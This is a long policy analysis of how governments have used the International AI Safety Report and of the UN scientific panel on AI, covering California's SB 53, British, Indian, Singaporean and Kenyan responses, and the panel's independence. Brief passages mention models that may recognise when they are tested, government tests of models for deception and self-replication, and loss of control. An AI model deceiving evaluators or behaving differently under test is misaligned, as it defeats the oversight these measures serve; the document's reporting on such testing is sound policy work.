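METR changed its test tasks between the two measurements, so some of the increase may come from that change. The ratio is too uncertain to use as a rate of progress. Even so, a labour ministry still planning around half-hour tasks in the summer of 2026 had probably underestimated the best systems. It could also overestimate them by assuming that an AI agent could now take over any three-hour job. A system that meets the 80% standard still fails one time in five, and test tasks are usually tidier than real work.

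An official can avoid most of this confusion by recording every score with its date, success rate and test version. The press release gives no success rate for its "multiple hours", and many journalists and ministers read a press release before the report.

### Findings that last longer

Scores and lists of products go out of date fastest. The February edition's examples of language systems include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Mythos Preview. It also has a table of tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, such as independently carrying out projects that last several days and solving mathematical problems that need new insight. That table describes expert opinion in late 2025, and a government should check newer evidence before basing a rule on any entry.

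Explanations of how something works usually last longer. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot advance the most capable models, because it needs a better model to copy, but it lets people with little money acquire abilities that were expensive for the original developer to create. The best teacher will change with each new release, but a government that wants to restrict access to a dangerous ability will still face this problem.

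Gaps in the evidence can also outlast several generations of models. In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, especially those they use only internally. That gap closes when companies disclose more or governments require them to, not when models improve. Better models also don't close the "evaluation gap", the difference between how AI performs in tests and how it performs in use. Researchers can narrow it only by designing better tests.

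Annual editions can explain mechanisms and gaps, because those sections will still be useful a year later. Updates seem most valuable for scores, new safeguards and new incidents, and for any discovery that overturns an explanation, as the rise of reasoning models did.

### What speed costs

In their article, Bengio and colleagues claimed that the October update kept the report's high standards, its expert input and the backing of 30 countries. The Expert Advisory Panel commented on both updates, but the updates name far fewer outside reviewers than a full edition does. The October update names five outside specialists who commented, and the November update names three. The February edition names 71 informal reviewers, as well as the companies and civil society organisations that read the full draft.

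The number of reviewers for the updates is unclear. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists four Australian organisations as contributors to the updates, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence, but the updates do not mention them. All four reviewed the February edition, so the department may have used the same list for every publication.

Some mistakes got into the updates. In the November update, the reference for China's AI Safety Governance Framework leads to a California law. The October update cites an Anthropic report on the company's own safety testing without the asterisk that marks company evidence. Neither mistake changes a finding, but a Chinese official who looked up the reference would have reason to wonder how carefully the writers had read China's rules. A reader who relies on the asterisks would mistake Anthropic's report for independent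 work.

The annual edition goes through a longer review than a Key Update, but it is not always more precise. The October update states that the AI system in the US cybersecurity competition found 77% of "synthetic" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws created for the test, and repaired 61%. The executive summary of the February edition describes the 77% as vulnerabilities "present in real software". Both descriptions can be right if the organisers put artificial flaws into real programs. But the word "synthetic" matters to a security official, because flaws made for a competition may be easier or harder to find than those that programmers leave by accident.

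Publishing quickly also means relying more on evidence from companies, because they can test a model before anyone else has access to it. About a quarter of the references in each update have an asterisk marking them as company sources (44 of 168 in October and 40 of 175 in November). The updates rely most on company evidence for some of the most sensitive subjects. The October account of how criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks relies heavily on reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the November figures on prompt injection come from developers. Independent researchers may need months to check such claims. Waiting a year would give them more time, but they would still lack the companies' private data.

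The burden on governments is harder to measure. Nominees had to comment on two updates as well as a full draft within a few months. A nominee backed by a large agency can send a draft to specialists in biology and computer security, while one who works almost alone in a small ministry may have time for few comments or none. Officials who work in another language also need a translation, and the scores may have changed by the time they get it. More frequent updates could therefore make the report more salient in well-staffed capitals and less legitimate elsewhere, even though every government on the panel formally has the same chance to comment.

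These drawbacks are a reason to keep updates short and narrow rather than to stop publishing them. The next edition can correct an error in an update, after more people have read the draft, but evidence held back until then would come too late for officials who had already made a decision. The case for an update is weaker when it would include a disputed judgement, such as how likely a loss of control is, because a small group of reviewers might miss a serious objection and governments would have little time to raise one.

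## How governments with different priorities have used the report

The two ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues want different things from it. Britain's Kanishka Narayan stresses trust and adoption and names no particular risk. He hopes AI will bring "security, opportunity and growth" to every country, and he mentions the AI Security Institute as one of the institutions his government supports.

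Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, goes into more detail, picking out model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain ability. He describes the world's frameworks for managing AI's risks as immature. He also calls for inclusion, institutional readiness and access to computing power. He lists concentration of power among the edition's subjects, although the edition has no section on it.

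### Four steps of uptake

A foreword costs a government very little. To judge how much use governments have made of the report, it helps to separate four steps:

1. A minister or legislator cites it in a speech or similar statement.
2. Officials adopt its definitions or categories.
3. Officials cite it as a reason for a rule or a budget.
4. Evidence shows that it changed a decision.

Four of the seven jurisdictions in the table have at least quoted the report. Only California has adopted its definitions and cited it as a reason for a rule. There is no evidence that the report changed a decision anywhere. Public documents probably understate its influence, because officials can use it in private advice without citing it.

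| Jurisdiction | Strongest public evidence of use | What drew attention |
|---|---|---|
| California | A reason for a law | Evidence dilemma, categories of risk |
| United Kingdom | Statements by ministers and a peer | Fast progress, safety as a condition for growth |
| India | A minister's foreword | Immature risk management, access to AI |
| Singapore | A minister's remarks | Harmful images, cyberattacks |
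| European Union | No official use shown, but shared experts | Not known |
| China | No official use shown, but a university digest | Not known |
| Kenya | No official use shown, but a university launch and press coverage | Deepfakes, jobs, low adoption |

### California: a law to produce evidence

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models assess risks, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the models down. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then asked three academic leaders to advise the state.

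Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published their working group's conclusions in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They write that they "build directly" on the first full International AI Safety Report. They adopted its definition of artificial general intelligence as a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks, and its three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They also kept its distinction between harms with established evidence, such as scams and biased output, and those with growing but unclear evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control.

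Bommasani and colleagues base their argument mainly on the evidence dilemma. They reason that officials who lack evidence can adopt rules that produce some. A state can require companies to publish information about their models, protect outside researchers who test them, and collect reports of harmful incidents. Each measure is useful even if the worst fears prove wrong, because it helps the state find out whether they are justified. The International AI Safety Report describes the dilemma but does not recommend this response.

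The working group left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment, which the January 2025 edition covered, explaining that Newsom had asked about the governance of frontier models. It added material of its own, including the history of how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented evidence about their products. The group also had to update the science, writing that evidence on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks had grown since its draft in March.

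State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, amended a new one, SB 53, after the working group finished, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The official analysis for a July hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), responds to critics who thought the evidence too limited to justify regulation by citing the International AI Safety Report's passage on the evidence dilemma. According to the analysis, the bill "seeks to implement" the working group's recommendations. That version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it would have given developers 15 days to report a critical incident.

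Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law mainly requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also protects whistleblowers. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), Singer and Phillips-Robins call the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

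This is the best evidence of the report's influence, but it doesn't prove that the report changed the outcome. Wiener had wanted a stricter law in 2024, and Newsom asked for advice four months before the first full report appeared. The working group also cites other research on policies that generate evidence, so it might have reached the same principles without Bengio's team. The two groups also overlapped. Bengio reviewed the California draft, and its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, were in the writing group for the 2026 edition of Bengio's report.

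### Britain: growth first, with its own testers

British ministers have distributed the report and praised it, usually in connection with growth. On the day the first full edition came out, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, sent a copy to the House of Commons science committee and promised copies for the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. In his letter, Kyle (2025) began with the government's plan to use AI to raise growth and living standards, then introduced the report. He cited its finding that people will enjoy AI's benefits safely only if its risks are managed, and noted that the report makes no policy recommendations.

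In the UK government's launch statement, Kyle said safety must be "baked in from the outset", but he said more about jobs and public services. A finance minister could easily accept this version of the report, because it presents safety as a way to get more people to use AI.

On 3 February 2026, the day the report's second edition came out, Lord Tarassenko cited it in the House of Lords and said that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated (Hansard, 2026). He asked whether the government would set up an expert commission, convened by the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, to study what this might mean.

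Lord Leong, answering for the government, did not mention the report or say whether there would be a commission. He replied that the institute had run more than 30 tests of frontier models in the previous couple of months, checking for dangers such as deception and the ability to self-replicate. Britain is one of the few countries with its own institute that can give ministers newer and more detailed results than an annual review, so they have less need to cite one.

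Another peer, Viscount Colville, asked whether Britain might copy a Californian requirement that developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk before releasing a model. Leong talked about skills and support for small businesses. California had by then responded to the evidence dilemma with a rule that other legislatures could consider, and that rule came up in Parliament on the same afternoon as the new edition.

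### India: local risks and access to AI

India has a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, and Vaishnaw presented the 2026 edition as a guide for national strategies. Three months earlier, a committee set up by his ministry had published such a strategy, the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). None of its 51 endnotes cites the International AI Safety Report. The committee did cite RAND, an American research organisation, on loss of control, and the US and Chinese action plans on AI diplomacy.

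The committee's six categories of risk are malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and national security. Some of these would be familiar to a reader of the report. But by "systemic risks" the committee means disruptions to the supply of AI caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. This is a third meaning of the term, different from those in the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's AI Act. Officials from India, the European Union and Bengio's secretariat could therefore agree that systemic risks matter while referring to different risks.

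The categories do not mention biological weapons, a major subject of both full reports. The committee pays more attention to risks that depend on conditions in India. For example, it warns that AI could help people find out a foetus's sex from medical scans, which would make illegal sex-selective abortion easier. It recommends a risk framework specific to India and a national database of AI incidents, so that officials can base rules on harm that has occurred there.

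The committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The government offers startups and researchers over 38,000 specialised chips at subsidised rates. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, complains in his foreword that a few global players control the computing power, data and models. This may explain why Vaishnaw mentioned concentration of power in his foreword to an edition of the report that hardly covers it.

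India and California read much the same science but placed the burden of proof differently. California asked companies for evidence before a disaster could happen, while India preferred voluntary measures until it had evidence of harm within India. The Indian committee did not cite the report, so it is unclear whether its members rejected the report's emphasis or worked from other sources.

The same priorities shaped the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a shift in international attention from safety to diffusion, as many countries feared that economic barriers or unsuitable systems would exclude them from AI. In a podcast, Singh and Ravindran (2026) dispute that India left frontier risks behind. The Indian guidelines cite work on incident reporting by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor. The summit programme gives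 their view some support, as it included a session on how developing economies could help write safety standards instead of just following them, according to the Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*.

### Singapore and Kenya: harms that people already see

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, spoke alongside Bengio at the same summit. Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, discussed two of the findings he had presented. One concerned AI-generated sexual images, and she described a new law that requires online services to remove harmful content once someone has notified them of it. Singapore passed the law in 2025, before this edition of the report, and Teo did not claim that the report had prompted it.

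In discussing the finding on cybersecurity, Bengio had talked about attackers using AI. Teo added that they can also attack AI systems themselves, especially several agents working together. She said her government was experimenting with such agents and had to decide how much freedom to give them.

Teo wants the governments of South-East Asia to begin with "near and present dangers" because their ministers hear from angry constituents about fake images. She fears that if the discussion seems too theoretical, her colleagues will lose interest before they have built any cooperation. This is a good argument about where to start, but a region that follows it could spend years on watermarks and takedown rules without discussing biological weapons or loss of control.

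She explained Singapore's interest in safety by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore makes no aircraft, but it runs a major airport, so it has to care about how other people build and maintain aircraft. Many small states are in the same position with AI because they will use models that they did not build and cannot easily inspect.

In Kenya, Daystar University hosted a release of the 2026 edition. The newspaper The Standard covered it at length, focusing mainly on deepfakes and scams, with some attention to jobs, loneliness and the low use of AI in Africa. It reported that AI had so far had little effect on Kenyan or African labour markets, and it explained the evidence dilemma without using the term. It did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

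The coverage shows that the findings reached Kenyan readers, but not that the government used them. Kenya's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel works in a ministry, so officials there have a direct route to the report. The public evidence of interest so far comes from a university and a newspaper.

### Europe and China: experts in common

The European Commission describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Some of the people named on the chapter's title page have also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind the chapter, and his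 vice-chair was Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the first full report. Marietje Schaake, who chaired another group, later became a senior adviser to the 2026 edition.

These experts surely brought what they had learned on one project to the other. But their membership in both does not show that any clause of the code came from the report, since they would have known the research anyway. The EU also needed measures that a company could follow and a regulator could check, which a survey of evidence does not provide on its own.

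The overlap also creates a credibility problem. Bengio's team gave a cautious verdict on the European code in its November 2025 update, but a government that dislikes the European approach could still object that Bengio was commenting on rules he had helped to write.

There is less evidence from China. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, Liu and Yuan (2026), research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai, introduced the new edition to Chinese readers three weeks after its release. They ask whether the world has become safer since the previous year, and their title refers to a balance between risks and opportunities. Their article is an academic digest and does not show which findings the Chinese government accepts. A Chinese professor sits on the Expert Advisory Panel, but what he passes on to officials is not public.

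### Summaries, translations and briefings

Few officials will read a full edition, so the 2026 edition has a one-page list of seven key developments, followed by a three-page executive summary. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) condensed it further into six highlights for the press. The highlights cover deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks but omit job losses and loss of control. An employment ministry that read only the press release might conclude that the report was of little use to it.

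The UK government published Arabic translations of the executive summaries of Bengio's interim report and the first full report by Bengio and colleagues. An official who reads Arabic but not English can learn the main findings from these summaries, but needs the chapters to check how strong the evidence is for a particular finding. The chapters are much longer and much more expensive to translate.

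Some governments add a local introduction. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a short web page for each Key Update that lists Australia's nominee, Liming Zhu, and the Australian organisations that contributed, so Australian officials know whom to ask about a finding. It has similar pages for the full reports.

Elsewhere, academics have done this work. In New Zealand, Knott's *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* condensed the first full edition into 41 slides. He wrote that the edition was supposed to inform the Paris summit of February 2025, but "that didn't happen". In Ireland, the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026) quotes Susan Leavy, a member of the centre and a senior adviser to the 2026 edition. Her main lesson was that advanced AI is rapidly becoming more capable. She added that people hand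 over mental tasks to AI and turn to it for company, with effects that nobody yet understands well.

Officials can ask questions at a briefing, which they cannot do with a summary. DQ Channels' *AI Safety Connect debates on risks, digital divide and industry implications* describes a panel in India that included Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition. The secretariat's international lead took part in a Singapore conference in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025). Such events suit governments that can send someone. For a ministry with two people working on AI, a call with its country's own nominee may be more useful than a summit panel, but most countries do not have a nominee.

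### Agreement or selective reading

When rival governments cite the same report, their agreement that it is worth citing is significant, but they may still disagree about what it found. Tarassenko, for instance, gave the Lords a stronger version of the main finding than the edition's list of key developments, where Bengio and colleagues write that capabilities "have continued to improve". Wiener did something similar with the Californian study. Its writers argue neither for nor against any particular legislation, but in a statement quoted by MultiState he took it to mean that policymakers "must act with haste".

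Governments inevitably focus on some parts of the report more than others, and some of this selection is harmless. A minister responsible for online safety, for example, should pay more attention to fake images than to laboratory equipment. Selection does damage when a reader uses only the convenient half of a finding. The evidence dilemma is a useful test of this because it gives reasons against acting too early as well as too late. The Californian committee used the passage to support SB 53 but printed both halves, so the bill's opponents could have quoted the same lines against it.

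A better sign of agreement is a government accepting a finding that makes its own policy harder to defend. Vaishnaw came close to doing this when he called risk management immature in a foreword that also promoted wider access to AI. Kyle conceded less in his letter, because the finding he quoted supported what he already wanted to do.

Governments can also agree without citing each other or the report. India's committee recommended human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure to prevent loss of control, which many of the report's writers would probably welcome. Counting citations misses such agreement, and may overstate agreement when a government only mentions the report politely in a speech.

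### Working without recommendations

Because the report makes no recommendations, governments can more easily support it in public. Kyle could send it to Parliament without accepting a list of demands, and Vaishnaw could write a foreword while his ministry advised against a new AI law. If Bengio's team had called for licensing of advanced models, both men would have had to explain why they were not introducing it.

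California shows how a government has to adapt the international assessment's general findings before using them in law. A working group of three leaders, two lead writers and 13 other writers turned those findings into eight principles for the state. Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse a bill, and elected politicians wrote the rules. At each stage the advice became more specific and came from people closer to those the rules would affect.

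Many administrations have nobody to turn scientific findings into policy. At the summit in India, Lee Tiedrich, who moderated Teo's panel, said that small businesses and charities often ask her for practical tools because they have no scientific staff. Small ministries lack such staff too. Teo argued that understanding safety is useful to policymakers only if they can translate it into workable standards, rules or laws. She also warned that badly targeted rules could give citizens a false sense of protection.

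Bengio's team could help such governments by comparing the options on a question many of them face, without telling them what to do. Teo asked, for example, whether watermarking is the right way to deal with AI-generated images. The 2026 edition already explains that skilled people can remove watermarks. A comparison could add what watermarking costs, how well it works compared with labels or takedown rules, and how many staff a regulator needs to enforce each option.

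## The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, wrote the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and appointed its 40 members. This gave a say in its creation to most governments, which have never had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel that comments on Bengio's reports. The UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers subjects ranging from crop forecasts to children's rights, including several that Bengio's team had dropped from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

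### How governments created the panel

The United Nations' *FAQ* traces the idea for the panel to an advisory body on AI that reported to the Secretary-General, António Guterres. Governments first promised the panel in September 2024, in a UN agreement on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. They took another eleven months to settle the details, which the General Assembly adopted in resolution 79/325, without a vote, on 26 August 2025.

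The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required Guterres to publish an open call for candidates and recommend 40 of them. He had to balance regions and genders, include people from countries at different levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the 40 to terms that end in February 2029. The United States voted against the appointments.

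The panel's members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most the rules allow. Eight members come from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. Russia and Iran, which Britain did not invite to the Bletchley summit, each have a national on the panel. Kenya and Indonesia have no nationals on it, although both have nominees advising on the International AI Safety Report.

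Nationality is an imperfect measure of balance. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse counts as the Ethiopian member but works for a Microsoft laboratory, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. Joëlle Barral, the French member, works for Google DeepMind.

### What governments can and cannot do

Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Chinese and American members do not represent their governments. The panel's members elect their own leaders: two Co-Chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one, and no more than three Vice-Chairs. They can set up working groups as needed and consult outside experts informally. The General Assembly limited their work to non-military uses of AI.

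The resolution has no clause that lets governments review or approve the panel's text. They can give their views when the Co-Chairs brief the Assembly, up to twice a year. The Assembly held an informal briefing on 19 June 2026, twelve days before publication (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Delegates could object to the panel's direction there but could not require changes to the text.

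Governments have more power over the panel's future than over the wording of its reports. They pay for much of its work through voluntary contributions, and they can decide whether to continue it when they review the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. A government that dislikes the panel's findings can therefore argue for changing or closing it well before the members' terms end.

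The resolution also omits some rules that a scientific panel needs, such as how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of governments decides these rules, but the AI resolution did not lay out a process for making them. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text because it was politically convenient.

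As a result, outsiders cannot tell how the members settle disputes over wording. For the International AI Safety Report, the Chair settles such disputes, and a nominee can publish a dissent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary report as "a broad consensus" and does not expect members to endorse every point. The report includes no dissents, so readers cannot see which points divided the members or how deeply.

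Governments also disagreed about who should run the secretariat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and asked for help from across the UN system. In practice, the head of that office coordinates the secretariat. Rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office. Three drafters from the United Nations University answer to the panel on content.

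### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and had three months to write its report. It met once in person, for three days in Madrid, and more than 60 times online. The report is 58 pages long, has 386 references, and covers seven domains.

| Domain | A main finding | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | AI is moving from producing answers to taking actions | How to test systems that may recognise a test |
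| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for one task brings measurable gains where trained staff and infrastructure exist | Whether tools that work in one place will work in another |
| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills, data and reorganised work | Whether savings on single tasks add up across an economy |
| Security, systems and environment | AI is advancing faster than people can reduce its risks | How much energy and water AI uses over its life cycle |
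| Human rights, information and democracy | The design of persuasive systems does more harm than single outputs | How private conversations with AI affect whole societies |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People use chatbots for company and mental health advice far ahead of the safety evidence | The effects of years of use |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist | Which of them work |

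The panel repeatedly found that AI's benefits depend on how people use it. Its clearest example is an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better. When the researchers tested the students later, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the hints reduced this harm. An education minister would not have seen the harm from the practice scores alone.

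### How the panel handles uncertainty

The panel often presents conflicting studies side by side, and it does not attach a level of confidence to each finding. For example, in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that a country's institutions influence how AI affects its labour market. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different methods and covered different groups of workers, so institutions may explain only part of the difference.

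The panel's most useful passage on uncertainty concerns economic forecasts. Cautious estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. A survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters found that most of their disagreement was not about how fast AI will improve. Experts who assumed the same rate of progress still disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it. A finance ministry therefore cannot settle what AI will do to the economy with a better forecast of AI progress alone.

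The panel also lists seven areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions. On biological and chemical weapons, for example, it reports that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the panel's haste. The executive summary says that AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories sped up materials discovery tenfold. The body of the report gives a tenfold increase in data throughput, which is a weaker claim because producing data faster doesn't necessarily speed up discovery by the same amount. The main text of the economics chapter gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth, but a footnote gives the same figure for productivity growth as a whole.

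The error in the summary matters more because many officials will read only the summary. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Officials who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore get the stronger claim without the passage that corrects it.

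### What breadth gains and loses

The UN panel has dealt unevenly with the subjects that Bengio's team dropped. A data protection authority will find a discussion of surveillance and an analysis of more than 700 decisions by its European counterparts. An environment ministry will find a list of harms, including water use and electronic waste, but no figure for how much electricity or water AI consumes. The panel mentions copyright only in passing.

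Security officials also get less detail from the UN panel than from the narrower report by Bengio and colleagues, which splits the possibility of losing control of AI into questions that researchers can test. The UN panel gives the subject a few paragraphs. It states that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom, but doesn't estimate how large the risk is. An official who wants the evidence behind that statement would do better with the narrower report.

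A broad assessment helps readers connect problems that belong to different ministries. The panel reports that AI models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, that medical translation fails in some of the same languages, and that companion apps become riskier when developers simply translate them. A health ministry, a children's commissioner and a telecoms regulator might each treat their own problem as a local fault. Together, the findings suggest that these problems share a cause, because developers build and test mainly in English.

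The panel also strays from the standard of being policy-relevant but not prescriptive. It writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a recommendation. It suggests that Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers. These may be good ideas, but a government suspicious of the UN could object that a panel with a UN secretariat is arguing for more UN programmes.

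### Access without control

For countries with little AI industry, the most important finding is that access to AI does not give them control over it or ensure that it will work safely for their people. For example, in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides", and smallpox into syphilis. A clinic that bought such a system because of its English results could harm patients.

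The panel concludes that AI is not ready for such uses unless somebody has adapted and tested it for the language and culture concerned. A health ministry can ask about this adaptation and testing before it signs a contract. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. The panel also cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems, but says developers do not yet serve them.

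Control is harder to obtain. Anyone can download open-weight models, so a country can use them while keeping sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot withdraw them. But users can remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. Building a leading model from scratch now takes so much money, energy and talent that the panel thinks countries may have to form coalitions to share the effort.

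Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* questions whether more investment would bring independence. A country may have its own data centres, run by its own firms, and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. This objection is consistent with the finding, since the panel also distinguishes access from control. It means that a government should ask which parts of a new data centre a foreign supplier could withdraw.

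### Safety evidence that companies control

Countries with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, have more reason to worry about the panel's conclusion that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The companies that build the most capable models also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and no outside body verifies them. The developers' home governments are in the best position to change this because the companies fall under their laws.

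The panel's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed longer programming tasks than Bengio's February edition had reported. In security tests, it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used advanced models to search its Firefox browser for flaws and made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Because attackers could use the same skill, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. A private company therefore decided who could repair their software first, and most governments had no say.

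The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* complains that the evidence for this account comes from two Anthropic documents and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme. The complaint is fair. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, who use an asterisk, the panel does not mark company sources in its references, so readers have to check for themselves. But the complaint also supports the panel's point, because even a UN panel has to rely on what a company and its partners publish when only they can use a model.

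### The Geneva dialogue and the plans for 2027

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Assembly planned for the meeting to include speeches by governments, a presentation of the panel's report and discussions by theme. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs, who are not the same people as the panel's, write a summary afterwards.

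Delegates could not adopt or amend the panel's report. Mila, Bengio's institute, reported that the panel's Co-Chairs saw it as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. But delegates had only five days between publication and the meeting. A large ministry could divide the report's seven domains among its specialists in that time, while a delegate from a small one would have struggled to read more than the summary. Euronews (2026) reported that Guterres had promised, when the Assembly appointed the members, that the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", but equal access to the report doesn't achieve that if some governments have nobody to read it.

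The panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Meanwhile, it can issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. It issued one in September 2026 on an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, and has named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible future subjects.

In 2027 governments will also have their own text to negotiate. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must consult them on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. This may protect the science, because a government that objects to a finding can contest the common understandings, where bargaining is legitimate, instead of the panel's wording. But it also lets governments agree on priorities that have little to do with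 what the panel found.

### What the rules on independence cover

Guterres presented the panel at its launch as the first global, "fully independent" scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise does not cover salaries, so Barral can take no instructions from Google and still have a professional interest in how governments treat the company.

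One reason to include such people is that they know how companies build and test AI. Before the Assembly settled the rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested using their knowledge while limiting their influence. Companies and civil society would each have a separate advisory council, and each working group could include at most three experts with ties to industry. The final resolution contains neither the councils nor that limit. By contrast, the International AI Safety Report lists none of its writers as employed by a large AI developer.

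The Assembly requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also does not specify what happens when a member has a conflict, such as whether the member must leave the room during a discussion or only fill in a form.

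A different rule applies to donors, whose voluntary contributions must be public. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* points out that the panel does not disclose the amounts, and that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence. The article also questions whether the panel sets its own agenda. The resolution lets members choose the subjects of their briefs, but the panel has also offered to take on new tasks from governments. A sceptical reader therefore has little evidence to rule out that a donor or government has changed a finding, though none of this proves that one has.

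### The dispute over funders of AI companies

On 25 September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, in which Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. The headline names OpenAI and Anthropic.

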